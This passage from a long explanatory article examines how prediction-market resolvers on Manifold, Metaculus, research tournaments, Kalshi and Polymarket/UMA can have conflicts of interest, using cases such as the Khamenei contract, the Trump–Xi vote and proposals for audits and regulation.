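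Nothing suggests that this judge had inside information about a lawsuit or could affect its result, but they did control what counted as a win. If their account is right, their changes to that definition hurt their existing position, which is evidence against simple self-interest. It isn't conclusive, because someone who planned to buy more Yes shares would benefit from lowering the price first, but the public trading record would show whether the judge bought more. The changes could also have harmed others who had bet Yes under the earlier wording. Even if the judge was unbiased, the conflict drove away at least one trader whose view might have improved the forecast.

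In the third case, the creator had inside information but almost no influence over the answer. On 20 May 2023, a new user created markets on whether a "well-recognized" letter or statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. The creator already knew that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, was preparing a short statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Traders without this knowledge quickly pushed the May market from 50% to 10%. The creator bought Yes shares the next day.

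Some traders suspected inside knowledge. Others suspected that an unknown user was buying Yes shares and planned to resolve the market falsely, so Manifold's staff promised to correct any wrong resolution. This let people bet on the statement without judging the creator's honesty. The promise was a change from the company's "Nothing" of a year earlier.

The Center then asked the creator to delete the market, because a leak could have spoiled the launch. The creator sold their Yes shares, made the market harder to find and hid some of the comments. Manifold had mentioned hiding comments as an option but had not recommended it. These actions drew more attention to the market. Several other people with inside knowledge kept buying, and some agreed not to push the price above 55% so they could continue to buy cheaply. One of the site's best forecasters was 95% sure somebody had inside information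 but was uncertain about the timing. He estimated the chance at 55% on 29 May, bet accordingly and lost a sizeable sum.

The statement came out on 30 May, and the market resolved Yes. "Well-recognized" was vague, but the signatories included the heads of leading AI companies and the statement made headlines, so Yes was clearly right. The people who bet No lost because others knew more than they did, and they would have lost under a neutral resolver too. The creator's decision to hide comments was more questionable, since it restricted what traders could easily see while people with inside knowledge were still buying.

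### What the data can show

These cases became well known because the markets were large or the people were prominent, so they can't show how often creators rule in their own favor. The trader who described betting before and after a clarification also said that some resolvers had a history of bias towards their own positions, and called this a weakness of Manifold. Another user estimated that roughly one in twenty large Manifold questions had problems with their criteria. But nobody seems to have published an audit of misresolutions, a count of moderators' reversals, or a comparison of creators' profits in their own markets with their profits in other people's.

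The largest recent analysis, *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* (August 2026), measured accuracy instead. It covered yes-or-no markets that had lasted at least a week and attracted at least three traders, excluding annulled markets. About 36% of Manifold's markets had resolved Yes. Prices were about 8 percentage points too high three days after a market opened, but only about 1 point too high three days before it resolved.

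This is weak evidence that creators rule honestly, because the study compared prices with the creators' own rulings. If a creator always ruled falsely and traders learned to expect it, the prices would match the rulings and the market would look well calibrated.

A commenter also pointed out that the study had selected markets using information that wasn't available at the time of the forecasts, an error called lookahead bias. For example, a market might be about whether a company will release a product by December. If the release comes after three days, the creator can resolve the market Yes immediately, and the study excludes it for being too short. If the product never appears, the market usually runs until December and stays in the study. The filter therefore removes too many Yes results, which could explain part of the 8-point gap. The study's author accepted the criticism, found the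 problem harder to fix than expected, and decided to withdraw the post from public view.

Some of the figures for individual topics seem relevant to questions that creators control. Among 1,719 markets tagged as personal goals, 45.6% resolved Yes, above the site's average. Some people may falsely claim success, but it is equally possible that people choose goals they expect to reach, or that betting on a goal motivates them, as Manifold intends.

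The tag "new-years-resolutions-2024" had 6,082 markets, of which 16.3% resolved Yes. If these were personal promises, the figure would suggest that most creators readily admit failure. Early traders were far too optimistic about these markets. Forecasting 16.3% every time would have earned a Brier score of 0.136 (0.163 × 0.837), while the prices three days after opening scored worse, at about 0.174.

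But the tag may have little to do with personal promises. SirCryptomind used nearly the same phrase, "New Years 2024 Resolutions", while describing his plans as a moderator. Moderators had just resolved large numbers of markets at the end of the year, so the tag could mean markets due for resolution around New Year. That would help explain why there were more than three times as many as under personal goals, and why so many resolved No, since questions about whether something will happen by the end of the year often do. Neither figure measures honesty without an independent record of what the creators did.

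Manifold's trades are public and downloadable, so researchers could test directly whether creators' bets affect their rulings. They could take a random sample of resolved markets, including annulled ones and those resolved to a percentage, and record what each creator held at the time of the ruling. Graders who didn't know about the creator's bets would then decide each market again from the criteria and the evidence.

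If creators' mistakes were innocent, about half would favor their own positions. Suppose the graders find 20 misresolutions in markets where the creator had a bet, and 14 of them favored the creator. That would happen by luck about 6% of the time, so it would be only weak evidence of bias. If 70 out of 100 favored the creator, a result that lopsided would happen by luck less than once in ten thousand times. If one market in fifty were misresolved, the researchers would need to grade about 5,000 markets to find 100 misresolutions.

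An audit would have to treat ambiguous markets separately, because creators' bets and rulings can match there without any influence from the money. Manifold's many near-duplicate questions would help. If two creators with opposite bets asked almost the same question and each ruled for their own side, at least one of them was probably too generous to their own side. The audit should also check whether creators traded shortly before posting clarifications. It would tend to underestimate the problem, because second accounts would hide some bets.

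Comparing creators' profits would be much easier but less informative, because creators should make more in their own markets even if every ruling is right. They often know their subject well, understand exactly what they meant and can trade first. Auditing closing dates would be difficult because, according to the calibration study, Manifold replaces the planned closing time with the time of resolution when a market resolves early.

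### More questions or more trust

Self-resolution lets Manifold cover far more subjects than a site with editors could. Grugett counted more than 130,000 user-created markets, including over 1,000 on AI safety. Even a critical post, *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, accepts that letting people vet and resolve their own questions allows for many more questions. Metaculus requires a review, and the effort involved would keep some people from ever asking their question.

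When creators resolve their own markets, strangers have to guess how they think. *ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes a market on whether Russia would use chemical or biological weapons in 2022. The creator had promised in a comment to resolve an unclear case as N/A or at a percentage that seemed reasonable, such as 33% if there was a two-thirds chance that somebody had staged the attacks. The post argues that a professional investor deciding whether the price should be 5% or 10% would mostly study the creator's sympathies towards Russia and Ukraine. This problem would arise even if the creator were honest and had no bet on the market.

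How much this matters depends on the question. Friends who bet on whether one of them will finish a marathon know the creator they are trusting, and no outside judge would do better. The creator's bet is a minor concern in a market on a published statistic, or one with wording as definite as Manifold's Venezuelan question. Self-resolution is hardest to defend for large markets on contested public events, where many traders don't know the creator, the criteria leave room for judgement, and people elsewhere may quote the price.

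Manifold could, with almost no effort, make the conflict more visible by showing a notice whenever the creator holds shares, as the Nonlinear judge suggested. It could also extend its rule for ranked personal markets by asking creators of large public markets either not to bet or to name another judge. The main drawbacks are that creators often make the early trades that get a market going, and that a dishonest creator could still bet from a second account.

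Xmarket, another site with user-created markets, gives creators less power. Its *Resolving markets* describes a process in which creators propose an outcome, traders have 24 hours to dispute it, and moderators make the final decision. This process takes the decision away from creators who have bet on the outcome, but it adds a delay and brings back the work that Manifold wanted to avoid. Xmarket also keeps most personal-goal markets off its public lists because their creators can manipulate them more easily.

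In *Governing Ourselves*, a Manifold user proposed letting the community set new criteria for a vague market whose creator has gone missing. People would suggest criteria and bet on which suggestion would satisfy users most in a later poll, and the winning suggestion would become the rule. Active creators would keep control of their own markets. Critics objected that wealthy users could move the prices in this betting and that fake accounts could distort the poll. The proposal would also let people with shares in the original market influence the criteria that decide it.

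Traders can protect themselves to some extent with side markets on whether a creator will rule correctly. Some users have created them, and an early commenter worked out a fuller version with separate markets for what the creator would do if the event happened and if it didn't. Let s be the chance of a Yes ruling if the event happens, and w the chance of a Yes ruling if it doesn't. If x is the chance of the event, the main market's price should be

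p = xs + (1 − x)w,

which gives

x = (p − w)/(s − w).

Suppose the main market is at 65%, and side markets put the chance that the creator rules Yes at 100% if the event happens and 30% if it doesn't. The chance of the event is then (0.65 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 50%. The main price overstates that chance by 15 points, which can't be seen from the main price alone.

The side markets may attract few traders, which would make s and w unreliable. Someone also has to decide whether the creator ruled correctly, so traders have to trust that person as well. And a creator who can bet in a side market could bet on their own misconduct, then profit from a false ruling in both markets.

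Another proposal would let traders buy shares that pay out if a market is annulled. Most people would receive these shares automatically with a Yes or No bet and keep them as insurance, but more experienced traders could sell them to anyone who thought the question was badly written. Manifold would then pay the shareholders after an annulment and no longer have to reverse old trades. In *Will Manifold implement N/A shares by EOY 2025?*, traders at one point put the chance at 5%.

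## Operators who rule on their own questions: Metaculus, tournaments and Kalshi

At Metaculus, Kalshi and most research tournaments, the organisation that runs the site or contest resolves the questions, whereas Manifold lets authors or bettors do it. The organisation seldom gains directly from a Yes or a No, so it has much less reason to give a false answer than a creator who holds 300 shares. But it often writes the questions too, and it usually hears the objections to its own rulings. It also has to think about its track record, its sponsors or its customers.

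### Metaculus before a question closes

When a user submits a question to Metaculus, volunteer moderators elected by the community check the draft's wording before anyone forecasts on it, and return it with comments if it isn't ready. The author chooses the subject and much of the wording, but Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* forbid questions that give their author, or any other member of the community, the authority to resolve them.

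Moderators want criteria that leave the resolver little to decide. One check is Tetlock's clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively how it came out. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because two clairvoyants could disagree about what counts as decline. A question about whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's ranking of economies passes.

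Metaculus also rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they seem important enough to justify the work. The limit is sensible for a small staff, but it favours subjects with published statistics over those that need investigation. An operator can therefore influence what people forecast even if all its rulings are honest.

Once forecasting has begun, administrators decide whether to clarify unclear criteria. According to Metaculus, they mainly consider fairness to people who have already forecast. They are most willing to clarify a question that has just opened, contradicts itself, or lacks a detail they can add without changing the meaning much. If forecasters have relied on different reasonable readings, a clarification would hurt some of them, so administrators often leave the question unscored.

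They can also replace a source they consider defunct, obsolete or inadequate with a close equivalent, unless the question rules this out. The word "inadequate" gives them some discretion. Some questions are about what an official body will announce, while others use the body's figures as a convenient guide to the truth. Metaculus concedes that authors often don't make clear which they mean. Its question on the Venezuelan election, which its administrators resolved to Maduro, was unclear in this way.

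### When Metaculus declines to answer

One Metaculus question was whether Facebook would introduce, before 2026, a feature to explain its news feed recommendations. The author didn't know that Facebook had already done so when the question opened. Someone reading the question literally might have resolved it as Yes at once, or waited for Facebook to introduce another such feature. Administrators decided that the question was about the first such feature, which Facebook had already introduced, and resolved it as ambiguous.

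Metaculus contrasts this with a hypothetical question on whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030. Everyone knows about the bombings of 1945, so a sensible reader would assume the author means a new detonation. Both readings seem right, but they depend on what the author knew as well as the question's wording. Under the categories Metaculus adopted in 2023, the Facebook question would probably count as annulled, because the facts were clear and the author had assumed something false.

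Administrators may also annul a question because it would reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose a question asks whether a government is running a secret research project, and nobody could ever establish that it isn't. Administrators would resolve it Yes if evidence appeared and annul it otherwise. For somebody who thinks there is a 10% chance of evidence appearing, the expected contribution to their Brier score from a forecast f is

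0.10 × (1 − f)².

Metaculus warns that questions that can't realistically resolve No create bad incentives unless it annuls them. On such a question, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by forecasting 100%, even if they think the event is unlikely.

Annulment could also improve Metaculus's own published record, the accuracy of its community prediction, just as it would for forecasters who annulled only their own misses. If 100 questions have an average Brier score of 0.108, annulling two that scored 0.81 would improve the average to about 0.094. This is a reason for suspicion but not evidence that Metaculus does this. An outsider could check by asking graders who can't see the forecasts how each annulled question would otherwise have resolved. If the community would have scored worse on these questions than on equally difficult ones, that would suggest bias.

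### Objections and resolution councils

A forecaster who disagrees with a ruling can tag the administrators in a comment, who can resolve the question again if they decide the first answer was wrong given what people knew at the time. The administrators require stronger evidence for an objection to the criteria if nobody raised the problem while the question was open.

This rule makes sense because a forecaster who points out an ambiguity before the outcome is known can't be sure which reading will help them, while most objections raised afterwards come from people about to get a bad score. But some flaws become visible only when something unexpected happens, and forecasters then face the higher standard through no fault of their own. Appeals also go to the organisation that made the ruling, so they are more likely to correct an oversight than a bias that the staff share.

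Metaculus reserves Resolution Councils, which are named in a question's criteria, for questions that might be among the top 1% on the site by impact. It uses them to make an ambiguous resolution less likely. Council members choose the answer that best fits the question, and Metaculus can replace any member who isn't available.

A council makes it clear in advance whose judgement forecasters have to predict. But it exists to answer questions that administrators might have left unanswered, so it has more discretion than they do. A council works best if its members have no stake in the subject. Metaculus's description of the councils doesn't bar members from forecasting on the question.

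### Who rules in research tournaments

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, separated the roles most strictly in a contest it ran between 2011 and 2015. Several teams of researchers recruited volunteers and forecast the same world events, while IARPA supplied the questions and decided the answers. No team could grade its own forecasts, including the winner, the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped lead. The project's reputation still rests largely on that victory.

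IARPA funded all the teams and had little reason to prefer one of them. But it needed results within the life of the programme, which favoured questions that would resolve in months. The Good Judgment Project's public data include voided questions, labelled as such. This is good practice because outsiders can see which questions the organisers dropped and check whether the omissions helped anyone.

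In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, asked experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier contests) about the chance of human extinction by 2100 and other distant events. Nobody can resolve such questions in time to reward the forecasters, and if humans went extinct, nobody would be left to resolve them. The organisers therefore also asked participants to predict other participants' answers, and rewarded them for the accuracy of those predictions.

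With that method, the organisers only have to calculate the group's typical answer, so nobody has to rule on the actual outcome. It has the same weakness as paying arbiters to agree with each other, because people can score well by predicting a mistake the group shares.

The tournament also had questions about the next few years, which the institute could resolve itself. The institute's founders had a reputational stake in the results, since Tetlock's best-known work is about how well superforecasters perform. In 2025, the institute analysed the early results and reported little difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts. If it had biased its rulings in favour of superforecasters, it would probably have found a larger difference.

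Scott Alexander was at first in charge of the questions in his annual Astral Codex Ten contests, which later moved to Metaculus. The move meant that Alexander no longer resolved the questions, but it created a different conflict. His reports on the results compare individual entrants with forecasting platforms, including Metaculus, so Metaculus can affect its own ranking when it resolves a question.

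### What organisers still have at stake

The prize money gives an organiser little reason to favour an answer. Metaculus divides a tournament's prize pool among forecasters according to their performance, so a ruling changes who gets paid but not how much the organiser spends. Sponsors may care more about the answer. Metaculus often runs tournaments with nonprofits, companies or government agencies, which want clear results and may prefer a particular answer. If a health charity sponsored a question on whether its own vaccination campaign would meet a target, a No resolution could embarrass the charity.

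Operators can also have causes they want to advance. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded Metaculus, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the safety of AI and other technologies. AI is one of Metaculus's main subjects, so he has an interest in what its forecasters conclude about it. That interest does not show whether any particular ruling was biased, and it can have little effect on questions resolved by a published benchmark score.

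Staff who forecast on their own site's questions have a more direct stake, because their rulings affect their own scores. The easiest solution is to have a colleague who hasn't forecast on the question resolve it.

Annulling a disputed question can decide who wins a contest. Suppose Ana leads Ben by 0.25 on total Brier score with one question left to resolve. She gave that question 90% and he gave it 60%. Ben would win if it resolved No, but Ana wins if it is annulled.

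| Ruling on the last question | Ana's score | Ben's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.01 | 0.16 | Ana, by 0.40 |
| No | 0.81 | 0.36 | Ben, by 0.20 |
| Annulled | None | None | Ana, by 0.25 |

An organiser who would like Ana to win doesn't need to declare a false Yes. Finding a flaw in the question is enough.

### How Kalshi lists and settles a contract

US law treats Kalshi's markets as derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates them. After Kalshi's Contracts Team drafts the terms, the exchange can submit them through self-certification or preapproval, according to a 2025 federal court order reprinted in the *2026 Membership Book*. With self-certification, the exchange declares that the contract complies with the law and can list it without waiting for the CFTC to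 agree, so traders may be betting on wording that nobody outside the exchange has approved.

Kalshi charges fees on trades, so it benefits from a busy market whichever answer is right. With a hypothetical fee of 1% of the money traded, a market with $54 million in trades would earn an exchange $540,000 whether it resolved Yes or No. This makes the exchange far more neutral than a bettor, but it still has a reason to write questions that attract traders and to avoid rulings that drive them away.

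Kalshi also has an affiliated market maker, Kalshi Trading, which offers to buy and sell shares so that customers have somebody to trade with. A market maker can end up with many more shares on one side than the other, and the group would then gain from one of the answers. Kalshi has said that the firm is separate and gets no preferential treatment. That addresses the worry that it might see other traders' information, but common ownership would still give the exchange's owners a stake in the ruling. Publishing the affiliate's position in any disputed market would show whether the group stood to gain from one answer.

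An exchange can also avoid giving a verdict. In early 2026, traders argued about whether Cardi B had given a "performance" when she danced onstage at the Super Bowl. Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) reported that Polymarket decided she had, whereas Kalshi in effect gave refunds. Refunds may have been the fairest answer to an unclear question. But a refund annoys traders less than a ruling against them would, so an exchange that wants to limit complaints may use refunds too often, even if it has no preference between Yes and No.

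### The Khamenei market

Traders sued Kalshi over its settlement of a market on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave office before 1 March 2026. According to Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets*, Khamenei was killed on a Saturday, the day before the deadline, and the traders sued the following Thursday. The plaintiffs, Adam Risch and Yonatan Gliksman, want damages, the profits Kalshi made and better disclosure of its rules, according to Yellow's *Kalshi Faces Class Action Over $54M Khamenei Market*.

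Kalshi didn't pay Yes holders the full dollar because its rules had an exception for death. If a leader left office "solely because they have died", the contract would settle at the last traded price before the death. The plaintiffs argue in the *Risch v Kalshi complaint* (2026) that Khamenei had left office by any reasonable interpretation, and that the exception was fine print meant to avoid paying people what they were owed. Kalshi co-founder Tarek Mansour replied that the company doesn't allow "death markets" and that the rules had said so clearly, according to *Prediction market Kalshi sued over Khamenei trade carveout* (2026).

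The rules covered death, so the settlement is hard to call a misresolution. The plaintiffs have a stronger argument about how Kalshi presented the market. *Kalshi Refused to Honor Certain Prediction Contracts with ‘Death Carveout’* describes an email in which, according to the lawsuit, Kalshi conceded that many users had not fully understood the rules. That supports the claim that the market was confusing, but not that Kalshi never disclosed the exception.

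The plaintiffs also allege that Kalshi kept drawing people into Yes bets on 28 February, as reports of military strikes accumulated, while knowing it wouldn't pay them in full. This accusation is more serious because an exchange earns fees on such trades. Proving it would require evidence of what Kalshi knew and did that day.

The claim that Kalshi kept the winners' money is less convincing. When a contract settles at 40 cents, each Yes share pays 40 cents and each No share pays 60. The exception moves money from Yes holders to No holders, and the exchange keeps none of it. Mansour said Kalshi made no money from the market and covered all losses itself. The table uses invented prices to show what this would mean for three traders with 100 shares each if the contract settled at 40 cents.

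| Trader | Paid | If resolved Yes | Settled at 40 cents | After Kalshi covers losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought Yes at 20 cents | $20 | $100 | $40 | $40 |
| Bought Yes at 60 cents | $60 | $100 | $40 | $60 |
| Bought No at 70 cents | $70 | $0 | $60 | $70 |

None of these traders loses money, as Mansour said. But the first makes $20 instead of $80, so the plaintiffs can also say that people who predicted the event received only a fraction of their winnings. Kalshi pays $30 to cover the other two traders' losses. The affiliated firm's position would matter because any No shares it held would be worth 60 cents each instead of nothing.

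Kalshi had more discretion over which price to use. The rule quoted in the *Risch v Kalshi complaint* refers to the last price before the death. Finance Magnates' *‘Khamenei Out’ Market Becomes Legal Headache for Kalshi* says the settlement price was the last one before the news broke, while *Prediction market Kalshi sued over Khamenei trade carveout* says Kalshi calculated reimbursements from the last price before the death was confirmed. If Yes shares traded at 40 cents before the strikes, 70 cents when the first reports appeared and 90 cents just before confirmation, 100 shares could be worth $40, $70 or $90, depending on which price Kalshi used. The plaintiffs say Kalshi didn't disclose its method or the exact times. Publishing the time of the trade it used would let others check the calculation.

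The exception has a reasonable purpose, since a market that pays out when somebody dies gives traders a reason to want that death or even to cause it. Metaculus also forbids questions about an individual's death, but it suggests asking when the person will no longer hold office, which on an ordinary reading would include death. This wording avoids the confusion in Kalshi's market, though it is safer on a site where people forecast for points than on one where they can bet large sums.

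### What the 2026 federal rule leaves to exchanges

On 4 December 2026, the CFTC approved a rule on which event contracts exchanges may list. It replaces a 2024 proposal that would have banned all contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity. The Commission withdrew that proposal in February 2026 and published a two-step test in June (Gayed, 2026, *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*).

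The Commission first asks whether a contract involves one of those activities. Under the final rule, a contract involves an activity only if an event in that activity determines how the contract settles. For example, a contract on whether one country will attack another involves war, but a contract on the price of oil doesn't, even though a war may affect the price. If a contract does involve a listed activity, the Commission then decides whether the contract is contrary to the public interest. If it is, exchanges can't list it.

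In the second step of the June proposal, the Commission would consider whether a contract's settlement criteria were clear, objective and publicly verifiable, and whether the exchange had a suitable process for disputes (CFTC, 2026). Ambiguous, overly complex or misleading criteria would count against a contract. For sports contracts, the Commission noted that objective data reduce the risk of manipulation through "subjective judgment by individuals positioned to influence the settlement determination". This describes the conflict of interest directly, and the proposed remedy is to leave less to the resolver's judgment.

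Even in that proposal, no single factor was decisive and exchanges could still choose their sources, so an exchange could go on ruling on its own contracts. The final rule keeps the two-step test and has its own appendix on how the Commission will apply it. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) summarises the considerations as hedging and price discovery on one side, and manipulation and inside information on the other. That summary doesn't mention disputes, so the final rule may have changed or dropped the June wording on them.

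The test also misses many of the contracts most likely to be disputed. "Gaming" includes sport, which accounted for about $6 billion in trading in December 2025, according to Gayed. But Mahrous and Di Pietro found that Polymarket traders rarely dispute markets settled by official sports results. Elections, awards and economic figures generally fall outside the test, according to the CFTC proposal. A contract on a disputed election like Venezuela's would therefore normally avoid this review of its settlement terms, although the ambiguity there was much greater than in most football matches.

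Contracts outside the test still have to meet general legal requirements. An exchange must enforce the terms of every contract it lists and must not list contracts that are easy to manipulate. Those duties help traders more when an exchange ignores its own rules than when it writes an unclear rule and then chooses one of the reasonable readings.

PTG (2026), an association of professional trading firms, told the Commission that prediction markets depend on neutral exchange governance and on reliable settlement and dispute resolution. Its members have a financial interest in predictable rulings, but casual traders would benefit from them too. An exchange could make its governance more neutral by sending disputed settlements to an outside panel. That would cost money and delay payouts, so an exchange might reasonably reserve it for large markets with unclear outcomes.

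The timetable also limits what the regulator can do about a particular contract. According to CoinLab, a review must begin within ten days of listing and can last up to 90 days. KPMG's *Prediction Markets* pointed out that under the June proposal, a contract could trade before the Commission finally decided against it. A contract on next weekend's match could settle and pay out before a review finished. The Commission's separate proposal of 3 December, on protecting retail traders, covers matters such as advertising, undisclosed payments to influencers and credit-card funding.

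The June proposal included an example very similar to the Khamenei market. The CFTC said that a contract on whether a foreign leader would be out of office by a certain date involves assassination, unless the terms exclude that possibility. It offered an acceptable version that pays only if the leader leaves through electoral defeat, resignation, constitutional removal, a negotiated departure or natural death.

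This wording is clearer than a general question with an exception in the rules, but it doesn't specify what traders receive if somebody kills the leader. The exchange could resolve the contract No, refund everyone or use the last traded price. The trader in the earlier example, who paid $20 for 100 Yes shares, would receive nothing, $20 or $40 respectively. The exchange would also have to decide whether a death was natural if a leader died in hospital a month after an air strike.

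## Votes by token holders who may have bets: Polymarket and UMA

Unlike Kalshi, Polymarket lets holders of the UMA token decide disputed markets on its international site. These holders don't work for the company and may have bet on the markets they are judging. Polymarket adopted this system in 2022, the year it settled with the CFTC over allegations that it had broken US trading rules. *Strange Judges* (ReadOn, 2026) explains that leaving disputes to outsiders strengthened the company's claim to be an offshore platform outside the CFTC's jurisdiction.

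### From a proposed answer to a vote

When an outcome seems clear, somebody proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. Polymarket's documentation describes this step as open to anyone, but in August 2025 UMA's token holders approved a contract that accepts proposals only from whitelisted accounts. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) puts the initial number of accounts at 37. Their holders included employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA, as well as users who had made more than 20 proposals and been right over 95% of the time.

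Anyone can challenge the proposed answer within two hours by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the market resolves. A first challenge only leads to a new proposal, so that one mistaken or malicious challenge can't hold up a market for days. A second challenge sends the question to a vote of the token holders. In early December 2026, a market on bitcoin wallets attributed to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's pseudonymous inventor, reached this stage after traders challenged two proposals of Yes (EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026)).

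If the proposer or the challenger wins the vote, they get their own bond back plus half of the other's, a gain of $375. This rewards people for correcting errors, but the bond is a minor expense for anyone with a large bet. A trader who would gain $200,000 from a reversal would find a $750 challenge worthwhile even if it had only a 0.4% chance of succeeding.

Traders and voters then debate the question for 24 to 48 hours on Discord, a chat service. Voters have 24 hours to submit an encrypted vote, which they can change as often as they like (PolymarketGuide), and another 24 hours to reveal it. They get one vote for each token they have staked, or deposited in the voting system. Traders can keep buying and selling shares in the market throughout. The whole process takes four to six days.

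An answer wins if it gets at least 65% of all staked tokens and voters use at least 5 million tokens in total. Otherwise the question moves to another round. Holders of just over 35% of the staked tokens can block any answer, but they can't impose one. Anyone who votes for the losing answer or misses the vote loses 0.1% of their stake, which the system divides among the winning voters (UMA's *DVM 2.0*). Everyone who stakes tokens also earns new ones at about 17% a year, however they vote.

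Polymarket introduced new contracts in 2026 that keep the two challenges and the vote but give the operators more formal control. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm that audited the code in July, describes a UMA-owned link that replaces Polymarket's earlier software. UMA's team opens each request and sets its bond and challenge period. Only an approved resolver can finalise the result, and the system keeps a permanent record of any clarifications Polymarket issues. If UMA's process gets stuck, an administrator or arbitrator at Polymarket can settle the market directly. The auditors assumed that all these people would act honestly, so their report provides no evidence of what a conflicted operator could do.

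### Voting for the expected answer

UMA has no independent way to check the answer, so its rules treat whatever wins the vote as correct. UMA's *FAQs* justify this by appealing to a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. If voters can't communicate and all expect one another to be truthful, the truth is the natural choice. For example, a voter asked who won the Super Bowl has little reason to expect others to name any team but the real winner.

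The reasoning fails when voters expect others to choose a different answer. Suppose a voter has 100,000 tokens staked, worth $51,000 at the May 2026 price of 51 cents, and would lose $51 by backing the losing side. They are 90% sure that the true answer is Yes, but think there is a 70% chance that No will win the vote. Their expected loss is 0.7 × $51 = $35.70 if they vote Yes and 0.3 × $51 = $15.30 if they vote No, so voting No better protects their stake. If every voter reasons this way, No wins even though they all believe the answer is Yes.

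Freeman and colleagues' payment scheme partly addresses this problem by paying more for agreement on an answer that few people expected. UMA's penalty is the same whichever answer wins, so it always favours voting with the likely majority.

Encrypted voting stops people from copying one another's ballots, but voters can still look for clues in the arguments on Discord, how UMA settled similar questions, and the market price. The price is an awkward guide because traders are also trying to predict the vote.

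Some voters appear to follow the crowd. DL News' *Suspicious Polymarket activity triggers furore* describes a chat in which a token holder admitted to voting against their own view of how a market should resolve. As of mid-2025, the winning answer had received at least 95% of the vote in 26 of the 30 most recent disputes. Such margins would be normal if most disputes were easy, so they don't show how often voters suppressed their own opinions. UMA co-founder Hart Lambur says the system encourages people to vote for what they believe, because they expect to be "walking into a den of snakes" and don't trust what others tell them.

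### What a bet adds

A voter with a bet also has to consider what the ruling is worth to them. Let V be the difference between what they receive if their bet wins and if it loses, d the chance that their vote decides the outcome, and S the value of their staked tokens. Backing the bet against the likely majority pays if

dV > 0.001S.

The right-hand side of the formula is the full penalty, which is slightly larger than the expected penalty. The formula also leaves out the voter's share of other people's penalties, which is usually tiny. If 2% of the tokens are on the losing side, a winning voter with $51,000 staked gets about $1.

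The table shows how likely a vote must be to decide the outcome before the bet outweighs the penalty.

| Staked tokens | Value of the bet | Penalty for a losing vote | Break-even chance of deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10,000 | $1 | 0.01% |
| $51,000 | $10,000 | $51 | 0.51% |
| $2.3 million | $10,000 | $2,300 | 23% |
| $2.3 million | $1 million | $2,300 | 0.23% |

A stake of $2.3 million was about 5% of all UMA tokens in May 2026. Someone with that many tokens could easily decide a close vote, and the penalty would barely discourage them from voting to support a million-dollar bet. Someone with $1,000 staked will rarely decide a vote, but trying costs them almost nothing.

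UMA relies more on another deterrent, the fall in the value of voters' own tokens. It argues that the token would lose most of its value if holders corrupted a ruling, and voters have to wait a week before they can withdraw their tokens and sell. For a holder with $2.3 million staked and a $10,000 bet, a fall of less than half a percent in the token's price would cancel the gain. With a $1 million bet, the price would have to fall by 43%. A voter with $1,000 staked and a $10,000 bet would profit even if the token became worthless.

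The threat of a collapse in the token's price protects well against large holders with small bets, but much less well against several small holders with large bets who vote together. It also depends on people recognising a ruling as false, so a self-serving choice between two reasonable readings of a question is unlikely to trigger a collapse.

UMA says an attacker would need 65% of all tokens, which would have cost about $30 million at the May price, though buying that many would drive the price up. But only staked tokens count towards the threshold, so an attacker would need less than 65% of all tokens. The attacker could also rely on some other voters to join the side that seemed to be winning.

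### The announcement in the Trump–Xi market

A large voter can influence a market without casting the deciding vote. Two weeks into the Iran war in 2026, reporters asked Donald Trump whether he had spoken to Xi Jinping about it, and he replied, "I have." About $12 million in Polymarket contracts depended on whether the two would talk in March. Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed one.

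On 29 March, the price of Yes climbed to 96.5 cents, although there was no new report that the two leaders had spoken. A Barron's investigation, *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026), attributes the rise to a voter with roughly 10% of the vote who had announced a Yes vote on Discord. Polymarket then declared there was no consensus of credible reporting that the leaders had spoken. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the market resolved No.

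A tenth of the vote is far short of the 65% an answer needs. But small voters who want to avoid the penalty have to guess how others will vote, and a large holder's public commitment helps them guess. If enough of them follow the large holder, their votes give that holder's answer the majority it needs.

The announcement can also be profitable if the vote goes the other way. A trader who had bought 10,000 Yes shares at 50 cents and sold them at 96.5 cents would have made $4,650, even though the shares later became worthless. Voters don't have to vote the way they say they will on Discord, so a voter could announce a Yes, sell their Yes shares and vote No. Devor doesn't report that the voter who made the announcement had any shares. The two voters he found with bets in the market both bet on No and voted No.

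### What the newspapers counted

UMA's voters are mostly anonymous, but their votes and Polymarket's trades are on public blockchains. Journalists can use these records to investigate conflicts of interest, which they can't do at Kalshi because the company makes its rulings in private.

Devor drew a random sample of 50 markets that UMA votes had resolved over four months and used an AI coding tool to search the blockchain data. In 36 of them (72%), at least one voter had an active bet on the market. All the bettors he found had voted for the answer that would pay them. Given the sample size, the true share of markets with such voters could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 83%.

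The Wall Street Journal reached a much lower figure. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises the Journal's analysis, which linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct stake in the outcome. ReadOn reports more than 300 such disputes, apparently over a year.

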